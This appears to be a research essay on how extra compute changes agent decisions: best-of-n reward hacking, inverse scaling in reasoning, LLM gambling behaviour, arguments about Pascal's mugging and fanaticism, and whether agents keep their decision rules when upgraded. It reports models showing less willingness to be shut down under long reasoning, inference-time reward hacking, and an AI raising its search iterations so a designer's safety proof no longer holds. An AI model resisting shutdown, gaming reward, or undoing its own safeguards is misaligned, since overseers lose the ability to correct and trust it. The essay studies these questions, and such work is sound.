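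They tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 answers per question. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best of n | MMLU, pessimistic |
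|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

On GSM8K, 8,192 answers gave worse results than one answer with the weakest reward model, but better results with the others. The language model and questions were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the quality of the scores. The comparison between the two methods is less clear, because many differences are within the margin of error and Huang and colleagues used the best setting they found for the pessimistic method.

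### Whether quality can reverse more than once

According to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, real quality under best-of-n selection can change direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking". If they are right, a developer can find the best n by increasing it until quality starts to fall.

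However, the theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, and in that form it is false. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and useless otherwise. The program returns a good answer 10.9 percent of the time with one candidate, 12.8 percent with two, 8.2 percent with eight, 54 percent with 100 and 37 percent with 1,000. Quality rises and falls twice, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would choose two candidates and miss most of the possible gain.

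The theorem holds for best-of-n selection if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. This condition may be common. For example, a reward model might be reliable for most answers and unreliable only for those with the highest scores.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this case with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the scores correct for most answers but reversed the relationship between score and quality for the highest-scoring ones. Even when only the top 5 percent of answers had misleading scores, a more cautious method beat best-of-n selection by 10 percent from about n = 50, because the highest-scoring of 50 answers comes from that top 5 percent 92 percent of the time. The cautious method favours high scores but doesn't always take the highest. Tuning it requires some answers whose real quality is known.

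More data on people's preferences also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove an upper limit on the gain in quality from M comparisons between answers, assuming that quality is normally distributed. The limit is proportional to √(ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If pM rises from 1,000 to a million, the limit rises by only 38 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, their formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in quality. Under their rule for matching effort to data, the n in best-of-n selection can grow roughly in proportion to M. A developer who increases n much faster risks selecting for the reward model's errors.

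### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

A language model can also use more computing by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one setup they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other they didn't specify an amount, but collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

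The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contained irrelevant mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. With five distractions in the question and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest responses to 30 percent for its longest. Accuracy varied less for OpenAI's o3. The models' reasoning suggests that they kept trying to use the irrelevant information, so neither rare outcomes nor a faulty reward model explains these errors.

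In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but weak predictors. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades to check against largely corrected this.

When Gema and colleagues asked Opus 4 for more reasoning on logic puzzles, its accuracy rose, then fell, then recovered. When models chose their own response length, longer responses were generally less accurate. This second result is weaker evidence that length caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more while trying to resolve the resulting contradictions.

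Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would 60 percent of the time when it reasoned briefly and 47 percent when it reasoned at length. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and barely changed for R1. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, so Sonnet 4's result doesn't support a general rule about longer reasoning.

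These models are more than a year old, and Gema and colleagues built the tasks to expose such failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models that did worse, or no better, when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, longer reasoning improved their accuracy up to a point.

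### Gambles and Pascal's mugging

Newer language models treat simple gambles more like an agent that maximises expected value. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other strongest models, and its choices depended more on the setting.

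The gambles all had even odds, so they can't show whether this trend makes newer models more vulnerable to muggers. Mikaelson and colleagues say that tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs still need study. In gambles over 20 tokens, a model whose utility levels off at an astronomical sum would make the same choices as one whose utility has no ceiling. The models also differ in size and training, so the trend doesn't show what happens when a single model reasons for longer.

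The same difficulty affects *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), which compared ChatGPT 4o with o1-mini, a model built to reason before answering. Both were more cautious than people, and 4o was more cautious than o1-mini. For its gambling tests, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) instructed models to keep their reasoning under 800 tokens and not to reconsider, so those results apply only to short reasoning.

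*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning. At almost every level, a model's choices between lotteries failed to predict its choices in realistic dilemmas, so a model that refuses long shots in a list of lotteries might still accept one in a story about a stranger. With more reasoning, the estimated relationship seemed to become more negative, but most of the negative estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

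Longer reasoning may not give a model better probabilities either. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether each of seven leading models made probability judgments that were consistent with one another. The most consistent model did about 4.5 times as well as the least consistent, and persistent inconsistencies were unrelated to the length of the reasoning. An inconsistency too small to matter in an ordinary gamble could still determine how a model responds to Yudkowsky's mugger.

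None of these studies reports how longer reasoning changes a model's answer to Pascal's mugging. The mugger supplies the hypothesis, so a model doesn't need much compute to find it, but more reasoning could still change whether the model acts on it. Gema and colleagues found that models apply memorised solutions when a question resembles a famous paradox. Pascal's mugging is also well known, so a model that refuses to pay the mugger might only be repeating what people have written about the problem. An experimenter would therefore have to disguise the story.

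## Philosophical arguments over whether an unlimited agent should be fanatical

Suppose an agent refuses Bostrom's mugger when it can simulate a thousand worlds but hands over its wallet when it can simulate a quintillion. If fanaticism is right, the extra computing has corrected an oversight; otherwise, it has exposed a fault in the agent's standard for choosing.

Philosophers have mostly argued about fanaticism without mentioning computing. They ask what someone who already knows the probabilities and the stakes should prefer. Applying their principles to an agent with a growing computing budget goes beyond what they claim, except in the few places where limited computation is part of their argument.

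### The argument from ancient history

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor choosing where to give $2,000. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with the money. A research project on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Most people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson also finds that choice intuitive but distrusts the intuition, citing studies of how people treat small probabilities. In one, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

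Wilkinson's most compelling argument for fanaticism, by Wilkinson's own reckoning, rests on four premises.

1. The value of an outcome is the total value of everything that ever happens anywhere, and this total has no upper limit.
2. If option A is at least as likely as option B to reach every level of value, and likelier to reach some level, then A is better. This is called stochastic dominance.
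3. Adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options doesn't change which is better.
4. If an agent knows it would judge A no better than B whatever it learned about some question, it should judge A no better than B now.

Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some sure benefit and some small probability, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure benefit. Say the benefit is one life saved and the probability is one in a million. The agent also doesn't know how well life went in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have a lot to learn. The agent can't change how well those lives went, but by the first premise they are part of the total.

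Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and half the probability lies within a million lives' worth of value of the central estimate. Then a one-in-a-million chance of saving 3 million lives gives the world's total value a better chance of reaching any given level than saving one life for certain does. The sure life makes a difference only if the total would otherwise fall less than one life short of that level, which is very improbable when the spread is so wide. The long shot rarely succeeds, but when it does, it makes up a shortfall of up to 3 million lives. By the second premise, the long shot is better.

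The agent could then spend years on research until it knows exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained. The third premise implies that it will then rank the two options as if that value were zero, so it will judge the long shot no better than the sure life. The agent knows before it starts the research that it will reach this judgment whatever it finds. The fourth premise implies that it should therefore already judge the long shot no better, which contradicts the second premise. Wilkinson avoids the contradiction by accepting fanaticism. The same construction works for any sure benefit and any probability, provided the uncertainty is wide enough.

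Wilkinson doesn't apply the story to computing, but it implies that a larger budget can reverse an agent's choice. An agent that rejects fanaticism and keeps the first three premises takes the long shot while it is uncertain and the sure life once the question is settled. If it can settle the question by calculation instead of excavation, a larger budget will cause that switch, and the agent could have predicted it at the start.

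### Three ways to answer the devil

In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a devil repeatedly offers ten times as many years of life for a slightly lower chance of getting them. If a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, a finite chain of such trades leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. The agent can respond in three ways. It can accept the whole chain, which is fanaticism. It can refuse some trade however large the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or it can deny that preferences are transitive, so that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny transitivity, and they spend most of the paper on the problems with the other two responses.

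Timidity goes beyond ordinary caution because it requires an agent to refuse a trade that looks like an obvious improvement. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and would not swap it for a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas divide the swap into 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies the lives saved in the 9.9 percent of cases by ten and subtracts one from the lives saved in the remaining 0.1 percent, which looks like an obvious improvement. After the last step, the agent has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody otherwise, so it has to refuse at least one step to avoid the swap.

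An agent with the bounded utility function x/(x + 100), where x is the number of lives saved, accepts the first six steps and refuses the seventh. It turns down an almost one-in-ten chance of saving nine billion more people to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 993 people instead of 994. This caution is strange, though it is also strange for a fanatic to accept a near-certainty of saving nobody.

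### Premises that contradict one another

Jeffrey Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that Wilkinson's premises can't all be true. If fanaticism holds, one can build games like the St. Petersburg game that are better than any prize they can yield. If two such games, X and Y, are run independently and are identical except that Y's prizes are slightly larger, then Y is better than X by stochastic dominance. But any prize Y can yield is worth less than a chance to play X, so the agent knows that once it learns Y's result, it will judge Y no better than X. By the fourth premise, Y is no better than X now, which is a contradiction. So the second and fourth premises together rule out fanaticism, although all four together imply it.

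Russell finds a similar problem with an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, who object that a timid agent's choices depend on what happens in distant galaxies it can't affect. The natural general principle is that whatever two options have in common far away doesn't affect which is better. Russell tests this principle with a lottery W that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. By the principle, W here and W in a distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there.

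But X and Y can share W's coin flips, plus one extra flip. The extra flip determines which of the two lotteries creates a single life, and the other creates one life fewer than twice W's number. Each lottery still has the right probabilities. Together they always create exactly twice W's number, as two copies of W do, so the supposedly better pair is identical to the worse one.

Restricting their principles can repair both arguments. If the principle about distant galaxies applies only to options with finitely many possible outcomes, it no longer conflicts with stochastic dominance, and with some further assumptions it again leads to fanaticism. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to believe the restricted principle but not the general one, and he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

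The restriction fits an agent that samples, though Russell doesn't make this point. A sample of n worlds contains at most n different outcomes, so at every budget the agent compares only options to which the restricted principle applies. It could treat distant galaxies as irrelevant at every finite budget without contradicting itself, but still have no consistent way to do so in the limit.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible alternatives, and that the others count against fanaticism too. Given Russell's results, this seems right about at least Wilkinson's argument, which shows that we must give up some attractive principle, but not that it must be the refusal to pay muggers. The alternatives have to be judged by what each requires us to give up.

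### Utility with a ceiling

The most familiar alternative to fanaticism is to cap utility. Expected utilities then converge, which gives the agent a fixed target. De Blanc proved that they cannot converge for the agents he studied, whose utility is unbounded.

A drawback of bounded utility is that an agent near the ceiling is almost indifferent to further gains. Suppose an agent's utility is x/(x + 10¹⁰), where x is the number of good lives the universe ever contains, and x is already 10¹⁵. Its utility can rise by only about a hundred-thousandth before reaching the maximum of 1. The agent would therefore refuse a gamble with a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing everything, even if it would otherwise gain 10¹⁰⁰ more lives.

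The agent's choices also depend on lives it can't affect. It might have to choose between 100 extra lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹² lives. If the universe is otherwise empty, the sure gain is worth about ten times as much to it as the long shot. If other galaxies already contain 10¹⁵ lives, the long shot is worth about ten times as much as the sure gain. Beckstead and Thomas, and separately Wilkinson, count this dependence as a serious objection. Wilkinson adds that multiplying every payoff by the same number can change the agent's ranking of its options, even though under the first premise each extra life is worth as much as the last.

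A ceiling therefore determines the agent's choice in the limit only if its beliefs are held fixed. The agent may switch from the sure gain to the long shot if further calculation raises its estimate of how many lives exist elsewhere, and switch back if a later calculation lowers that estimate. The philosophers don't discuss this switching, but it follows from the dependence on lives elsewhere that they object to.

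Russell describes a non-fanatical agent that puts separate ceilings on the utility of nearby and distant value, then adds the two utilities. Distant events then don't affect its choices about what happens nearby. But no improvement in the distant galaxy, however large, could make up for some nearby losses.

If an agent's utility has an upper bound, it needs a lower bound too. Otherwise the agent could resist Bostrom's mugger, who promises happy days, but still give in to Yudkowsky's, who threatens deaths. Beckstead and Thomas find the lower bound harder to accept, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

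### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could instead treat any outcome with a probability below some cutoff as impossible. Its choices would then depend on how it groups outcomes, as with the million diseases. A 50 percent chance of ten happy years could count as one outcome or as a great many slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas think this problem makes the simple version of the rule hopeless.

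Beckstead and Thomas don't say so, but more computing can make this worse by letting the agent imagine the offer in more detail. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and the agent describes the ten years by a list of yes-or-no details, each equally likely to go either way. With 18 details, each version of the ten years has a probability of 1.9 in a million, and the agent wants the gamble. With 19 details, each version falls just below the cutoff, so the agent ignores all of them and becomes indifferent to an excellent offer.

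Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by discarding outcomes according to their value. Under their rule, tail discounting, the agent sets aside the best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed probability at each end, and compares the averages of the rest. It uses the discarded tails only to break ties. Dividing an outcome more finely no longer matters, and the agent's choices can stabilize as its budget grows. An agent that samples can approximate the rule by discarding the top and bottom millionth of its draws. If a mugger's promise has a one-in-ten-million chance of being true, an agent that takes just under a million draws discards nothing and has a 9.5 percent chance of being misled by a lucky draw. With ten million draws, it discards the top ten, and the mugger has practically no chance of misleading it.

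Any sharp cutoff still makes tiny differences in probability enormously important, because an astronomical gain counts for nothing if its probability is just below the cutoff, while a trivial gain just above it counts for something. Wilkinson points out that agents with a finite capacity for calculation can't measure probabilities precisely enough to apply such a rule. If the cutoff is one in a million, an agent needs something like ten billion draws to tell whether a probability is 1 percent above it or 1 percent below, and its choice may keep changing until then.

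A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability needs a reason for putting the cutoff in one place and not another. Wilkinson discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Smith that appeals to limited computing. Smith argues that real agents can't assign precise probabilities, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. Since they may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore outcomes within some margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this permission is itself a rule, which needs its own margin. Repeating the step doubles the cutoff, then triples it, and eventually allows the agent to ignore everything.

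Even if this reply fails, Smith's argument does not seem to apply to an unlimited agent. An agent that can estimate probabilities a thousand times more precisely needs a margin only a thousandth as wide, and in the limit it needs no margin.

Kaj Sotala's cutoff, which depends on how many gambles a lifetime contains, has the same weakness. An agent that decides a thousand times as often has a thousand times as many gambles over which to average its luck, so its cutoff falls by the same factor. Wilkinson considers a related argument by Bradley Monton, that we live only once and so can't rely on the long run, and replies that in moral matters the long run includes everyone's choices. That needs a lot of people. At the odds in Sotala's example, with one deal a second for 60 years, about 530 billion people would have to take part for a 63 percent chance that even one deal paid off. (Wilkinson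 suggests that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough.)

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek thinks probability is the wrong thing to measure. Kaczmarek would refuse a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, but would accept a gamble from a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now, even if the two offers have the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits our picture of the world, while magic would force us to abandon that picture.

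The first version of this proposal measures how far an outcome departs from the agent's model of the world, and it fails when the agent has several models. In Kaczmarek's example, an agent gives 49 percent credence to each of two rival models and 2 percent to a third. If it averages the distances and ignores whatever is too far away, it treats the event favoured by the third model as certain. The revised version lets the agent ignore outcomes that occur only in models it scarcely believes, provided those models together have very little of its credence. Counting the models together stops the agent from ignoring a serious possibility by splitting it into many models.

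This protects an agent with any budget from a mugger who simply raises the offer, as long as the agent's model of the world stays the same. But thinking can change which models an agent believes. Kaczmarek's example is physics, where two rival theories of quantum gravity each look absurd from the standpoint of the other. An agent that used its computing budget to study physics might come to take seriously a possibility it had been entitled to ignore.

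### Stochastic dominance on its own

Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument builds on Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), which draws a very different conclusion from the same mathematics. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires agents to reject stochastically dominated options and may require little else. This requirement is stricter than it looks for someone who cares about the total value in the world. It seems to permit almost any attitude to risk, but such a person is always uncertain about most of that total, and the uncertainty makes many ordinary gambles stochastically dominant, though not sufficiently extreme ones.

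The Cauchy distribution from the Indus Valley example shows where the line falls. The alternative in each row is saving one life for certain.

| Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved | Must the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | yes |
| 1 in a million | 2 million | 2 | no |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 | yes |
| 1 in 10 million | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹³ | no |

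If the chance of winning is below about 0.7 in a million, no prize is large enough to require the agent to gamble. The chance that Bostrom's mugger delivers what he promises is one in 10 quadrillion, far below that threshold, so the agent may either keep its wallet or hand it over.

The lowest chance that could make a gamble compulsory depends on the agent's uncertainty, and more knowledge has the opposite effect from more sampling. If research or calculation narrowed the spread from a million lives to 100,000, that chance would rise to about 7 in a million, and the agent would be free to refuse the gamble in the third row. An agent also can't establish dominance from a sample alone, because dominance has to hold at every level of value, including levels beyond the most extreme draw. The agent therefore has to assume something about the tails.

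It is less clear how much freedom this leaves in practice. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets means an agent must take many long shots with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and probably well below that. Someone who adopted the rule to escape fanaticism would still have to accept many gambles that look fanatical.

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a view between the two camps, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If that is correct, there is an alternative to calling the small-budget agent mistaken or the standard wrong, because two unlimited agents with the same beliefs could answer the mugger differently without either making an error.

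### Rival muggers

Another kind of reply keeps expected utility but disputes the calculation. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal now refuses to give a single probability that the mugger will keep his promise, regardless of what he promises. Instead, he offers a formula in which the chance of receiving x days of bliss falls roughly in proportion to x. He also supposes that the mugger promises x days with probability 1/2ˣ, which makes the offer nearly worthless.

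The mugger then introduces a boss. For a promise of x days, she says, 2ˣ other people are silently making Pascal the same promise. This cancels the 1/2ˣ, so the sum no longer converges. Pascal thinks the story has only a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. He can restore convergence with a formula that falls exponentially, but when the mugger asks why he chose it, he has to admit that his only reason is wanting to keep his wallet.

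For an agent that adds up the terms in order, the boss's story works like a very slow St. Petersburg game, because each term eventually adds about a millionth of a day. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day, as in Bostrom's version. If the agent believed the boss, it would hand over the wallet after adding roughly a million terms. With Pascal's discount, it would need about 10²⁴ terms.

Hiller and Hasan answer with a "many muggers" defence, modelled on the old objection to Pascal's wager that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. The mugger has drawn attention to one tiny chance of a vast reward for paying. If there are many other, unmentioned chances of similar rewards for not paying, Pascal can discount the mugger's offer.

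The condition that the rival possibilities are symmetric becomes harder to meet as the stakes rise. Bostrom's offer is worth 100 utils in expectation, and Pascal's wallet is worth 1. If the rewards for refusing are worth 99.5 utils in expectation, the balance in favour of paying is 0.5, so Pascal should keep his wallet. If they are worth 98, the balance is 2 and he should pay. The two sides must therefore match to within 1 percent, and if every reward were a million times larger, they would have to match to within a millionth of 1 percent. They may not match at all, because a man who says he will reward you for paying seems at least slightly more likely to do it than a passer-by who has said nothing.

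As an agent thinks more, its choice could switch between paying and refusing more than once. An agent that considers only the mugger's hypothesis pays. With a somewhat larger budget, it thinks of rival hypotheses and refuses. With a much larger one, it may find that the two sides differ by one part in a thousand, which is too little to matter at Bostrom's stakes but decisive at Yudkowsky's. Hiller and Hasan don't discuss budgets, but their Pascal is in a similar position because he keeps revising his probabilities as the mugger raises new possibilities.

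### Uncertainty about fanaticism itself

An agent might find these arguments inconclusive and give fanaticism some probability of being true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is enough to make the agent fanatical if it handles uncertainty between theories of value by maximising expected utility across them.

Suppose an agent has 99 percent credence in a theory on which no outcome is worth more than 1,000 utils, and 1 percent in a theory on which value equals the number of lives saved. Suppose also that the two theories measure utility on the same scale, which is a large assumption. The agent can save one life for certain, worth 1 util on both theories, or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹² lives. The long shot has an expected value of at most a thousandth of a util on the first theory and a million utils on the second, which is still 10,000 after weighting by the agent's 1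 percent credence. An agent that maximizes expected value across both theories therefore takes the long shot, even though it thinks the theory favoring that choice is almost certainly false.

Lowering the credence only raises the size of the prize needed. Beckstead and Thomas mention that some approaches to moral uncertainty avoid the problem, but a philosopher who likes expected utility can't easily adopt them.

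A small budget hides this result just as it hides the mugger. If the agent draws a theory along with each simulated world, in proportion to its credence, the combination that matters turns up on average once in 100 million draws. The agent needs about 69 million draws for an even chance of seeing it. With fewer draws, it will usually behave as if it were certain that value has a ceiling.

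## Whether an agent would keep its decision rule when it gains compute

An agent that pays Bostrom's mugger only after a quintillion draws needs enough compute to make them. Someone may upgrade its hardware, or the agent may rewrite its own program or build a more powerful successor. In the last two cases, whether the computing budget stays small depends partly on whether the agent wants it to.

### Reflective stability

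*Reflective stability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can rewrite itself or build a successor, it will only choose designs that think the same way in that respect. An agent that wants only paperclips is stable in that respect, since it would build only other agents that want paperclips. The entry also describes a weaker property, reflective consistency. A reflectively consistent agent would approve a successor like itself but might approve other kinds too. For example, a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold, would approve another satisficer, but it would also approve a maximiser, because building one clears the threshold as well.

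Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in 2013 as the "tiling agents" problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that wants assurance that its future selves will keep serving its goals. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give two reasons to care whether a rule is stable. A safeguard does little good if the AI system would rather remove it, and a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. A stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, though, as the paperclip agent shows.

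A more capable successor will usually do things its builder can't foresee. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors, because only an equally smart agent could foresee everything they will do. They call this the Vingean principle. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it would choose moves aimed at winning. An agent deciding whether to think for another minute is in a similar position, since it doesn't yet know what it will think. An agent that raises its own budget from 1,000 draws to 10 million is therefore judging a successor, even if it changes nothing else.

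Early work on the problem studied agents that rely on formal proofs. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system can't show that everything it proves is true, so such an agent struggles to prove that a successor using the same system is trustworthy. Demski and colleagues instead sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. In their most realistic version, the agent knows that its later choices will come from the same rule but doesn't know what they will be. Under several assumptions, it has no reason to force any of those choices in advance.

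One assumption is that the agent expects its later self's choice to be worth at least as much as the best choice it can name now. Demski and colleagues consider this rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows for an error of ε utils in this assumption, and shows that the error carries over without growing. The agent may then prefer to tamper with its later self, but it expects to gain no more than ε utils by doing so.

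For an agent that decides from a small sample, ε can be very large. Suppose an agent with 1,000 draws considers the good gamble, which requires a stake of 1 util and has a one-in-a-million chance of returning 10⁹ utils, and one of its draws is a win. The agent values the gamble at about a million utils, but it knows that a later self with fresh draws will refuse 99.9 percent of the time. That makes ε about 999,000 utils, so the result rules out little.

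### Two agents with a thousand draws

Consider two agents that each take 1,000 representative draws and pick the option with the best average. The first wants to maximise expected utility and stops at 1,000 draws because it lacks the compute to take more. The second aims only to do whatever looks best in 1,000 draws. They behave alike now, but with a faster computer the first would take more draws and the second would still take 1,000.

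The first agent should take the offer. With 1,000 draws it nearly always refuses the good gamble, so it gains only about 1 util on average each time it meets one, compared with 999 with 10 million draws. If it meets both gambles equally often, it should even accept an upgrade to just under 100,000 draws, where it is most likely to take the bad gamble. On average, that upgrade loses it less than a tenth of a util on each bad gamble and gains it 94 utils on each good one. But this agent must also accept whatever the extra draws reveal, including, at a large enough budget, a case for paying Bostrom's mugger.

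So a designer who relied on the small sample for protection would be relying on something the agent wants to change. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* describes a similar case, where an AI's program contains a search loop that runs exactly 100 times. Its designer has proved that the search can't find a malicious program that would take over the system, but the proof assumes 100 iterations. If more iterations give better results, the AI has a reason to raise the number, and once it does, the proof no longer applies.

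The second agent has to keep n fixed permanently, and leaving the number unedited in its code isn't enough. *Embedded Agency* points out that agents can also improve by making tools or by learning. An agent that can't edit n could still run its deliberation 10,000 times and pool the results, which amounts to 10 million draws. Its designer would have to forbid that too, and *Why Reflective Stability is Important* notes that any such ban is one more part of the system that can break under pressure.

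### Building a successor with ten million draws

Suppose an agent that takes 1,000 draws can replace itself with a successor that takes 10 million. They will differ in only one decision, whether to accept the good gamble. The successor is also slightly better at routine work, which is worth 0.01 utils.

The agent might predict the successor's choice from its own thousand worlds. In 99.9 percent of deliberations, none of those worlds contains a win, so the agent expects the successor to refuse the gamble, as it would itself. The only difference it sees is the 0.01 utils, so it approves. But the successor will almost certainly accept the gamble.

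Suppose a programmer tells the agent that the successor will accept. The agent looks at the same thousand worlds, sees the successor lose 1 util in every one, and refuses to build it. Learning what the successor will do has reversed the agent's decision.

A third way to judge the successor is by its accuracy. More draws from the same beliefs give better estimates of expected utility, and an agent can know this even if none of its draws is a win. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) studies this kind of trust between a person and an AI. The person doesn't know what the AI believes, but assigns probabilities to what it might believe and asks when the AI's greater accuracy justifies letting it decide.

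| How the agent judges the successor | No win among its draws (99.9%) | A win among its draws (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts its choice from the same draws | builds it | builds it |
| Knows it will accept the gamble | refuses | builds it |
| Trusts its greater accuracy | builds it | builds it |

An agent that wants to maximise expected utility can use the argument from accuracy, but the fixed-n agent can't, because better estimates of expected utility aren't its goal. Its best protection is to know what the successor will do, but this doesn't protect it indefinitely. If it reconsiders every day with fresh draws, it has an even chance of approving the successor within 693 days and a 97 percent chance within ten years. The successor won't change back, because returning to 1,000 draws would lose it about 998 utils on the next good gamble.

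### Successors that look better on a small test

An agent might test a successor instead of reasoning about it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automated test that always finishes can approve every real improvement and nothing else. For any such test, someone could write a program that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it. The same limit applies to a randomized test that must give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time.

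The guarantee returns if the test measures only what a program does within a fixed time and considers a fixed number of candidates. However, the score can then drift away from what the designer wants, even if no program tries to fool the test. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs that can illustrate this with 100 tasks. The first program solves all 100, but too slowly for the test, so it scores zero. Each update passes the test because the program solves one more task quickly, but the program also gives up on one it used to solve slowly. After 50 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50.

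Rare outcomes can cause the same drift in an agent that judges successors by sampling. Suppose each new version gains 0.01 utils in ordinary worlds but adds a separate one-in-a-million chance of losing a million utils. Each update lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.99 utils. With 1,000 draws per comparison, the agent still has a 90 percent chance of approving 100 such updates in a row, for a total expected loss of 99 utils.

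Moser and colleagues recommend retesting from time to time with a larger budget. In the sampling case, it would also help to compare the newest version with the original. It takes about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of finding the risk added by a single update. After 100 updates, the combined risk is one in 10,000, so about 7,000 draws are enough.

### What could justify a particular n

In the 2014 thread, DanielLC suggested always doing what a sampler with n draws would typically do. The fixed-n agent could stop changing its mind by following this rule. With n set at 1,000, it would refuse the ten-million-draw successor every day, provided it knew that the successor would accept the good gamble.

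To work out the typical choice, the agent has to know roughly how probable the win is. If it also knows the size of the prize, it can multiply the two, so it can no longer justify its refusal by a lack of computing power.

The agent then needs another reason for its choice of n, because the speed of its original computer stops being a reason after the first upgrade. A designer could choose n by deciding which risks the agent should take seriously. For the agent to notice a one-in-a-million disaster, n must be at least 693,000, and for it to ignore Bostrom's mugger, n must be below about 7 quadrillion. That range is wide, so the designer needn't be precise. But the reason for choosing a number within it is an opinion about which unlikely outcomes matter, so the agent has in effect adopted a probability cutoff and has to defend it as one.

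### Trading with an agent that changes its mind

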